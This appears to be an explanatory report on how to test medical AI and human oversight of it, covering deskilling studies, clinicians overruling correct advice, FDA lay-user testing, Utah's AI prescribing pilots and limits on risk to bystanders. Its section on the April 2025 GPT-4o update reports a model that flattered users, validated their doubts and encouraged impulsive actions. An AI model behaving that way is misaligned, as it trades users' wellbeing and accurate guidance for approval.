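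The main evidence for this comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected. Sánchez cautions that other things may have changed over those months, such as the mix of patients.

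A Norwegian study found no drop in doctors' polyp detection after they stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

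| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only clear change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. They showed no clear benefit afterwards, and neither group ended up worse than it started. The study included so few doctors that it could have missed a small loss of skill, and some of the inexperienced doctors performed only a handful of examinations in the last phase.

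In a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, adenoma detection stayed high over three years even when the doctors worked without AI, which argues against a general loss of skill. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group examined without AI. One possible reason is that the software draws attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The study wasn't randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

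The evidence that AI makes doctors less skilled is too mixed to be conclusive, but it is strong enough to justify checking. A hospital could have its doctors perform some examinations without AI each year and compare the results with earlier ones.

### Good advice that clinicians ignore

In the largest trial cited here of a language model in ordinary care, clinicians failed to follow good advice more often than they trusted the model too much, which is the problem behind much of the worry about automation bias.

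*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the electronic record system with or without an AI assistant. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma in medicine and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere. The assistant, built on GPT-4o, read the notes as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red light, with advice. Officers could ignore the advice.

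The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failures included returning with the same symptoms or needing emergency care. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated a lower failure rate in the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Officers in the AI group wrote better notes and treatment plans, and the researchers traced no serious harm to the assistant.

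A panel of family doctors then reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red light, the signal for a critical concern. The panel rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Yet the officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases and partly followed it in another 57.3%. The panel judged the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of those involved advice that the panel hadn't rated safe and appropriate, so officers responded unjustifiably to safe and appropriate advice in at least 634 cases.

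Red lights are the cases where the assistant disagreed most strongly with the officer, so the figures don't describe its everyday use. But they show that a clinician's power to overrule an AI system can work against the patient. In the mammography experiment, radiologists also chose a different category for about a fifth of the images when the AI displayed the correct one.

The same thing happens outside medicine. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on quiz teams that could ask AI for help. The teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one from the AI in 1.7%.

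### When the system is better than its supervisor

The formula for expected harm leaves out the harm done by overruling correct answers. Adding it gives a simple test of whether a human check improves accuracy. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the operator's catch rate, and *f* the share of correct answers that the operator wrongly overrules. If every caught error ends in a correct decision and every mistaken overruling ends in a wrong one, the operator improves on the system only when

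*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of trials (9.7 percentage points when it was wrong and 20.8 when it was right), so they caught 39% of its errors and overruled 28% of its correct advice. They made the right choice in 63.9% of trials, compared with the 75% they would have achieved by always following the AI. Explanations and more detailed advice helped a little, but only because people then followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad.

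As AI systems become more accurate, it gets harder for a human check to improve the results. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the operator catches 45.5% of its errors, as the very experienced radiologists did, the check helps only if the operator overrules fewer than 2.4% of the AI's correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 0.4% of cases, even an operator who catches 90% of its errors can overrule no more than about one correct answer in 280 for the check to help.

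AI systems have already outscored doctors on written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors, half of whom could use GPT-4. The doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the trial of doctors trained to use AI in Pakistan, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, and an Oxford study found a similar gap between models and lay users. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine also reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts.

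These comparisons probably make the models look better than they would in a clinic, where much of the doctor's work is examining the patient and picking out the relevant facts. In a written case, somebody has already done that. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o are far weaker than current models, so the gap on written cases has probably grown.

Counting errors also treats all of them as equally bad. A doctor who ignores an AI's reassurance and orders an unnecessary blood test makes a small mistake, while one who catches a tenfold overdose may have saved a child's life. A human check can therefore be worthwhile even if it lowers overall accuracy, as long as the user tends to step in when an error would be serious.

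One response is to use human checks only where they're likely to help. Sánchez describes an automated system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist reading each image. In its main trial, it detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients. A less drastic option is to send people only the cases where the AI is unsure, though how the AI presents those cases matters a good deal. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's two leading answers to such questions improved by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right, but did not clearly improve when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers showed no such imbalance.

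If an AI system is more accurate than the doctors who supervise it, their skill is a poor reason to hold it to a less strict safety standard, because patients' safety then depends largely on the system's own error rate, whoever is using it.

Doctors also can't be expected to notice that a system performs badly overall, because they see its results one patient at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before independent researchers had evaluated it. When they checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

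## Testing with the people who will use the system

A hospital can test a sepsis alarm on old records because the software reads the same data whoever is on duty. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types, so a test with prewritten questions can't show how well it will work for a parent who forgets to mention the child's weight. When the intended users are untrained, the test has to include untrained people, give them only the help they would have in real life, and score their final decisions instead of the system's answers.

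US regulators have used tests like this for years, for laboratory kits and for drugs sold without a prescription.

### Laboratory kits for untrained staff

A US laboratory needs a certificate before it can test human samples. A doctor's office can get an easier one, a Certificate of Waiver, if it runs only simple tests with an insignificant risk of a wrong result. Tests that the FDA has approved for home use qualify automatically. The maker of any other test has to show that people with no laboratory training get reliable results with it.

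The FDA's *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020) describes how to study a test kit with the people who will use it. The maker runs the study at three or more sites, with one to three untrained operators at each and at least nine in all. The operators should already work at the site, and the FDA encourages makers to choose the least trained staff likely to use the kit. They run the test between their other duties, using the instructions that will come in the box, which are written for a reading age of about 12. They get no coaching and can't watch or advise each other. They can phone a helpline only if buyers will have one too.

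The researchers split each patient's sample in two. An untrained operator tests one half and a trained operator tests the other, and neither sees the other's result. In the design that the FDA expects most makers to use, both operators use the new kit, so the study measures how much accuracy is lost when the operator is untrained. It doesn't measure whether the kit itself is accurate, and the FDA's *Recommendations for Dual 510(k) and CLIA Waiver by Application Studies* (2020) points out that studies of that question often use trained operators.

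Congress asked for this comparison of trained and untrained users in the 21st Century Cures Act, which also exempted decision software for doctors. The revised advice focuses on whether differences in training, surroundings or patients affect accuracy (Tobin, 2020, *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1998 (CLIA) Waiver Applications Final Guidances*).

The two groups' results have to agree more closely when a wrong result could do more harm, so there is no single pass mark. Until 2020, the FDA suggested testing at least 120 positive and 120 negative samples for a yes-or-no test, with 95% agreement on each and a confidence interval that went no lower than 89%. For a test that gives a number, it suggested about 360 samples, with roughly 95% of results inside an allowed margin and none so wrong that it could endanger a patient.

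Nine operators is very few, even in a study with hundreds of samples. If one in ten staff members misreads the instructions in the same way every time, a group of nine has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of including none of them, and the study would then show excellent agreement.

The FDA partly makes up for this by having the maker test the kit as well as the people. If the instructions call for three drops of blood, the maker tries everything from one drop to six and records which amounts give wrong results. The kit should then detect those mistakes and, ideally, give no result when they occur. The FDA recommends against relying on training alone to prevent harm. A medical chatbot could follow the same principle by not giving a child's dose until it has the child's weight.

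### Drugs without a prescription

A company that wants to sell a drug over the counter has to show that people can use it safely without a doctor. This may require up to three kinds of study in addition to the usual trials of the drug.

A label-comprehension study tests whether people can understand a drug label and apply it. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives the example of asking participants how many teaspoons to give an 8-year-old who weighs 52 pounds. The study should be open to almost anyone who could buy the drug, and people who read poorly should make up the same share of participants as they do of US adults. The company has to measure literacy directly, because years of schooling don't reliably show how well someone reads.

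The company sets a target for each important message in advance, depending on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. To pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who understand the message has to be above the target. The FDA doesn't set a sample size, but larger studies make the target easier to meet because they give narrower intervals. With a target of 85%, a message that 90 out of 100 people understand would fail, because the interval starts at about 82%. If 270 out of 300 people understand it, the interval starts at about 86% and the message passes.

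The FDA also advises against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice answer, because people who don't know the right answer tend to pick it. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which chatbot users say they would check medical advice with a professional.

Understanding a drug label is different from applying it to oneself. In a self-selection study, people read the label, consider their medical history and decide whether the drug is right for them. RAPS reports that the FDA wants these studies to include people with low literacy and, where necessary, extra people who shouldn't take the drug. In 2005, FDA advisers voted against non-prescription sales of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug, largely because too many people in the maker's study chose it when the label should have led them not to.

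Neither study shows what people do at home, so a company may also need an actual-use study, in which people take the drug without supervision. In the study for Opill, a daily contraceptive pill, nearly a third of participants reported taking more pills than they had received. The FDA still approved Opill in 2023, making it the first pill of its kind approved for sale in the US without a prescription. Self-reports are evidently unreliable about how many pills people take, and they are probably no more reliable about what people do with a chatbot's advice.

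### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is close to a self-selection study for chatbots. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, in groups that reflected the national population. Each participant read one or two of ten short medical scenarios, written as though the reader had the symptoms. They then said what kind of care they needed, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions led them to that choice.

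Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each had a different chatbot, built on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the internet before it answers. The fourth group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers.

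When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in under 34.5%. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

People without a chatbot did about as well at choosing the level of care and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. They were also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that a doctor would want to rule out. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the illness was. For these users, a chatbot that could almost always identify a relevant condition was no more helpful than a search engine, and it was less helpful for naming conditions.

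### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often the model had mentioned a relevant condition at any point.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a person | Person named one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
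| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the model gave its advice, and by at least 34 more between the advice and the person's answer.

Much of the first loss occurred because people left out information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

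The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The larger loss came afterwards, when people had to decide which suggestions to believe. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. People's final lists were 38.7% correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Their catch rate was therefore low, although a few users noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

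The scoring may explain part of the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favors long lists, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But the scoring can't explain the gap in choosing the level of care, where everyone gave a single answer, or why the group without a chatbot did better.

The study weakens one argument for holding AI systems to the same standard whoever uses them, namely that a product's error rate is the same for every user. The formula for expected harm accounts for users catching some of the model's errors, but in these conversations users also caused errors by leaving out facts the model needed. A doctor who knows which symptoms matter would probably get better answers from the same model, even before catching any mistakes, so a developer that measures the error rate with doctors' questions would underestimate it for the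 public.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Developers often test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's scores with its users' scores. Across 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than the users' score for naming conditions in all 30, and for the level of care in 26. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

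The model's exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how difficult people found the scenarios, so they were little use for predicting where people would struggle. An exam question gives the model the relevant facts and requires an answer, whereas people in the study struggled mainly to supply the facts and recognise the answer.

Testing with simulated patients is more realistic, and it is cheap. The researchers gave GPT-4o the scenarios and had it consult the three models as a patient with no medical knowledge, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for the real participants.

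The simulated patients were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right level of care or none did, whereas real people disagreed with each other. The simulated results were only weakly related to the real ones for level of care and unrelated for naming conditions, so a developer couldn't correct the simulated scores by subtracting a fixed amount. One likely reason is that a language model playing a patient still uses the whole scenario, describes it clearly and interprets the reply correctly.

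### How far the results still apply

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are far weaker than the ones people use now, so the 34.5% is not a reliable description of current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

There is some reason to think they would. A model that asks for missing symptoms before it answers could prevent much of the first loss, and one that gives a single clear recommendation could prevent some of the second. But the models of 2024 could already identify a relevant condition nearly every time, so more medical knowledge alone would have helped these participants very little.

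The participants weren't ill, either. A person with a real headache knows more about it than a few paragraphs can convey, but may also be frightened or in pain. And the scenarios covered mostly common conditions, which people may recognise without help.

A developer could settle much of this by repeating the study with each new model. The researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in total. Even if staff, doctors and software cost many times as much, the total would be very small for a company whose chatbot answers health questions from hundreds of millions of people a week.

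### Testing on the people most at risk

Even a nationally representative sample would include few people with any particular vulnerability. For drugs, the FDA's solution is to recruit extra participants who shouldn't take the product. Chatbots have no list of contraindications, but some people are in more danger than others from the same answer.

Kempermann and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model how to get in shape for a big event. The model suggests a moderate calorie deficit, regular exercise and no fewer than 1,200 calories a day. That advice is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

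The table breaks down their scores for health advice, on the scale from 1 to 7, by model and vulnerability.

| Model | Generic user | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

The generic score was slightly too pessimistic for people with few problems, but already about one point too high for people of medium vulnerability.

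Kempermann and colleagues used two rankings to choose which facts about the person to add to each question. For each topic, 100 regular chatbot users ranked what they would be most likely to mention, and ten professionals ranked what mattered most for safe advice. Even adding the facts the professionals chose didn't close the gap, so teaching people to give better information wouldn't be enough.

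Given the Oxford study's results with simulated patients, scores from a language model seem more useful for deciding whom to recruit for a test with real people than for replacing that test. For instance, a developer could ask people who have recovered from an eating disorder to judge the advice, without exposing anyone who is still ill to it.

### What a clean record can show

Even a good test before release involves a few thousand people at most, so it can easily miss a rare harm. In a staged release, the developer makes the system available to successively larger groups and decides before each step whether to go ahead. Each group then serves as a test for the next one.

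Suppose a system has served its first 100 users without harming any of them. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A cautious upper limit for *p* is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If testing finds no harmful cases among *n*, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The limit is 3% after 100 clean cases and 0.6% after 500. One harmful case raises it to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.95% after 500 cases.

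The FDA's old figure of 360 samples for laboratory kits follows the same logic. If none of the 360 gives a dangerous result, the rule puts the upper limit on the rate of such results at 0.83%, and the agency wanted that limit below 1%.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review by a physician. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

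| Patients | Physician's role | Upper limit on harm if nothing has gone wrong by the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Whether a rate of 0.6%, or about one in 167 patients, is low enough depends on the harm. It may be acceptable for a rash that clears up when the patient stops using a cream, but not for a severe reaction. To rule out a severe reaction rate of one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 patients with no such reaction. Restricting the system to a few mild treatments therefore does more for safety than testing it on the first 500 cases.

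The limits in the table are also a little optimistic. During the first stage, a bad prescription reaches a patient only if both the AI and the physician get it wrong, so a lack of injuries is weak evidence that the AI would be safe on its own. The number of prescriptions that the physician refuses or changes is more informative. If the physician refuses or changes none out of 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The AI could also be making mistakes that the physician misses, as trained users often do.

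The second stage, which covers only 400 people, is the first in which patients receive prescriptions that nobody has checked. If none of them comes to harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm when the AI works without prior approval is 3/400, or 0.75%. Some side effects take weeks to appear, so the company would also have to wait before counting the later patients as unharmed.

The rule assumes that cases are independent and that later patients resemble earlier ones. If Nolla changed the model after the 300th patient, the first 300 cases would be much weaker evidence about the new version. The first customers of an online acne service may also be younger or healthier than those who come later.

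Once the physician checks only a sample of the AI's decisions, rare mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Utah has an older pilot with the company Doctronic, in which AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. If the first 250 contain no mistakes, the upper limit on the mistake rate for that class is 1.2%. It makes sense to count each class separately, because a system that handles blood pressure tablets well may still make mistakes with diabetes drugs. But if one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, reviewers checking 10% will take about 10,000 renewals on average to find the first dangerous one.

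Doctors in the state have objected to the older pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026, about three months after the pilot began, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending it in a letter. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Less than six months after the letter, the state also approved the acne pilot.

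The state argues that it needs evidence from these pilots before it can write good rules. The Utah Department of Commerce describes them as a way to collect data on the real effects of AI over 12 months, with some legal barriers temporarily removed. That is a reasonable aim, and reviewing every early case is much better than releasing a system to everyone and waiting for complaints. But the first patients should know that they are taking part in an experiment.

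The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's contract with Nolla, states that the arrangement isn't an endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI. But a patient who hears that the state has authorised an AI prescriber may well assume that somebody has already shown it to be safe. The contract leaves patients who suffer physical harm free to seek compensation under any law that it doesn't expressly waive.

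### The GPT-4o update

A lack of reported harm is evidence of safety only if someone is looking for the harm. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to the account OpenAI published that May, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

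The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests. The company had also given it to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and the results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers, however, had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

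A few experts felt vaguely uneasy about the ChatGPT update, but the figures from many users were favourable. OpenAI relied on those figures and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The update had reached everyone by April 25, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28.

A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured the same thing more precisely. People often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model can score well on the figures OpenAI was watching. The training had a similar weakness, because OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the influences keeping sycophancy in check.

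The experts were right in this case, but giving every expert a veto would cause problems because experts can disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to messages about mental health, using the same instructions. Their agreement was poor on every measure, ranging from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

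The psychiatrists seem to have disagreed because their priorities differed, not because they were careless. In interviews, each described a consistent approach. One put safety first, another gave priority to keeping the person engaged, and the third paid most attention to culture. Three raters are too few to show how common such differences are, but averaging their scores would hide them, because a response that one psychiatrist considers dangerous and another excellent would come out as mediocre.

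A developer can address this by finding a way to measure an expert's concern. If a tester feels a model has become too agreeable, the developer can write conversations in which a user announces a plan to stop taking prescribed medication, and count how often the old and new versions object. It can then run a small trial to see whether real users make worse decisions with the new version, whatever they think of it. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when the user figures look good, and would give more weight to testers who try the model by hand.

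## Risk to people who neither use the system nor agreed to it

Testing an AI system with its intended users can show how often those users come to harm, but it shows little about the risk to people who never use the system, such as patients whose records are stored on a hospital computer that someone else's AI model breaks into. Regulators in several dangerous industries set a separate limit on the risk to such bystanders, which stays the same however skilled the operator is.

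### Limits for rocket launches

The FAA mostly leaves the safety of people aboard a private spacecraft to informed consent, but it sets numerical limits on the risk to everyone else. The current rule, *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (eCFR), allows a launch only if the risk stays within those limits.

| Group | Highest risk to any one person, per launch | Highest expected number of casualties in the group, per launch |
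|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Neighbouring operations personnel | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 |

A casualty is someone who dies or is seriously injured. The individual limit protects the person in the most dangerous spot, so it determines which areas an operator has to clear. The collective limit covers the group as a whole. An expected 0.0001 casualties per launch means that 10,000 identical launches would cause one casualty on average.

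Neighbouring operations personnel work at the launch site or one next to it. They have no part in the launch, but their safety, security or other critical work has to continue. The US Air Force and NASA require these workers to have training or a trained escort, but the FAA (2019) did not when it proposed higher risk limits for them. It argued that the slight increase in risk was justified without training because the workers' presence was necessary and clearing a site could send more than a thousand people away for much of a day.

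An industry committee wanted the FAA to stop counting anyone with a permanent badge as a member of the public, arguing that these workers know and accept the risks. The FAA refused. The public's risk limit still applies to a cleaner with a permanent badge, because cleaning can be postponed.

A rocket can meet the limits without being reliable. Wilde (2019), in *FAA Proposed Consequence Protection Criteria for Flight Safety Systems and Flight Abort*, puts the failure rate for the first launches of a new rocket at about 30%, even for experienced manufacturers. Yet no US space launch had caused a public casualty by then. A rocket that fails 30% of the time can meet the collective limit only if its failures cause an average of no more than about 0.00033 casualties each (0.0001 ÷ 0.3). Operators keep the average that low by launching over thinly populated areas, moving people out of the way and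 ending the flight if the rocket strays.

Another part of the rule applies regardless of how likely a failure is. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average once it happened, the operator must be able to abort the flight or must show that the rocket is reliable enough. An operator therefore can't justify a possible disaster in a city by estimating that it is very unlikely.

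The Federal Register's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) describes US rules that also categorize drones by how badly they could injure someone on the ground. Before these rules, a pilot without special permission could fly only over people who were taking part in the operation or were under cover.

### A small risk to each of a million people

Suppose debris from a launch could fall on a city of a million people, and each resident has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty. Every resident is within the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1, which is 10,000 times the collective limit. To launch legally, the operator would have to cut the average resident's risk to one in ten billion.

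If each person faces the maximum individual risk, the collective limit allows only 100 people to be exposed (100 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0001). So the individual limit decides whether the launch can go ahead when it exposes a handful of farmers, and the collective limit decides when it exposes a city. The objection to exposing a city is that the launch would probably injure or kill somebody, even though each resident's risk would be much lower than the risk from crossing the road over a year.

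The collective limit applies to each launch separately, so it doesn't cap the total risk. Walsh reports in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* that the FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and expects as many as 507 a year by 2036. If every operation carried the maximum risk allowed, the public could expect one casualty every 49 years at 204 operations a year and one every 20 years at 507.

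A small risk per use can harm many bystanders when an AI system is widely used. If a model harmed one bystander per ten million uses, a doctor who consulted it daily would almost certainly never see a case. At a billion uses a week, the model would harm about 100 bystanders a week. To keep total harm from growing with use, regulators would have to tighten the limit on risk per use as use grew, or set a separate limit on the total.

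### Radiation limits for workers and the public

Radiation rules separate workers from the public more sharply than launch rules do. A US facility licensed for radioactive material may expose a member of the public to at most 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, excluding background radiation and the person's own medical treatment, according to eCFR's *§ 20.1301 Dose limits for individual members of the public*. The limit for an adult worker is 50 mSv a year.

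Workers accept the radiation dose as part of a paid job, and their employers have to tell them about the hazard and monitor those likely to receive a substantial dose. None of this is true of other people. The public's limit still applies to a visitor who enters a controlled area. Once a worker declares a pregnancy, the limit for the fetus is 5 mSv over the whole pregnancy, even if the worker is an expert in radiation safety.

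For 50 years, facilities have also had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). This required them to go below the dose limits where they practically could. In July 2026 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, proposed replacing ALARA while keeping the limits (NRC, 2026). Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was removing ambiguity, not lowering safety standards.

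ALARA matters most when a small dose reaches many people. According to the American Institute of Physics, the draft rule would keep the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is completely safe. By a common estimate, 1 mSv adds about 5 in 100,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer. If a million people each received 1 mSv, about 50 would eventually die from it, even though nobody had exceeded the limit. The NRC says its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, which is hard to reconcile with the model it plans to keep.

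AI developers would have the same incentive if a fixed limit were the only requirement. A company whose model was just within the limit would have no reason to add a cheap safeguard that would halve the remaining risk.

### Why bystanders get more protection

Bystanders have not agreed to the risk, can't control it, and often get little or nothing in return. A family under a flight path, for example, doesn't know there is a decision to make.

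Wilde (2014), in *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry*, lists unfair distribution of benefits and lack of control among the factors that make people angry about a risk, and rates both as high for rocket launches. Anger is a weak basis for a safety limit, because people can be angry about something nearly harmless. But these two factors would matter even if nobody were angry, because a person who bears a risk for someone else's profit has a complaint that the person profiting doesn't.

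The usual reply is that every useful activity puts other people at some risk. Driving, flying and heating a house all occasionally kill people who took no part in them, so a right never to face such risks would forbid ordinary life. Wilde similarly argues that because engineers can't fully test a rocket without flying it, any progress in spaceflight exposes the public to some danger. An average airliner flight causes about 0.000001 casualties on the ground, so a launch may pose as much risk as 100 airliner flights.

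The limit can't be zero, but that doesn't justify letting operators choose it or raising it because they are skilled. Comparisons with everyday risks can also mislead, because small risks add up. According to Wilde's 2019 paper, the FAA's limits are less than 1% of the annual risk that US pedestrians accept, but 100 new industries that each added 1% would double that risk. Hansson proposes a better test, which is whether the people exposed benefit from a fair system of risk-taking.

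### What research ethics leaves out

Medical research has detailed rules to protect participants but few to protect anyone else. US federal rules require ethics boards to protect "human subjects", roughly the people researchers study directly or whose identifiable data they use. The rules don't clearly require a board to weigh the risk to a volunteer's family.

The gap mattered in 2017, when a panel advising US government researchers considered whether it would be ethical to deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus to test vaccines. Most healthy adults recover from Zika easily. But the virus can spread through sex and cause severe birth defects, so some of the worst harm could fall on the volunteers' partners and future children. The panel concluded that such a study could be ethical under certain conditions but was premature, partly because of the risk to third parties.

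Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later ran a study of this kind and kept the volunteers in an inpatient unit after infecting them. The volunteers' consent justified the risk to them, and their isolation protected everyone else. HIV researchers who ask volunteers to pause treatment can't isolate them for months, and at least one volunteer has infected a partner.

An AI company testing a dangerous model is in a similar position. Its staff can accept risks to themselves, but they need some form of isolation to protect people outside.

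### The Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a bystander, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, the operator Uber employed to supervise it, sat behind the wheel.

The NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Its design didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms. The company had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving, so it relied on the operator to step in.

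Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with automation complacency, which is the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely checked the recordings.

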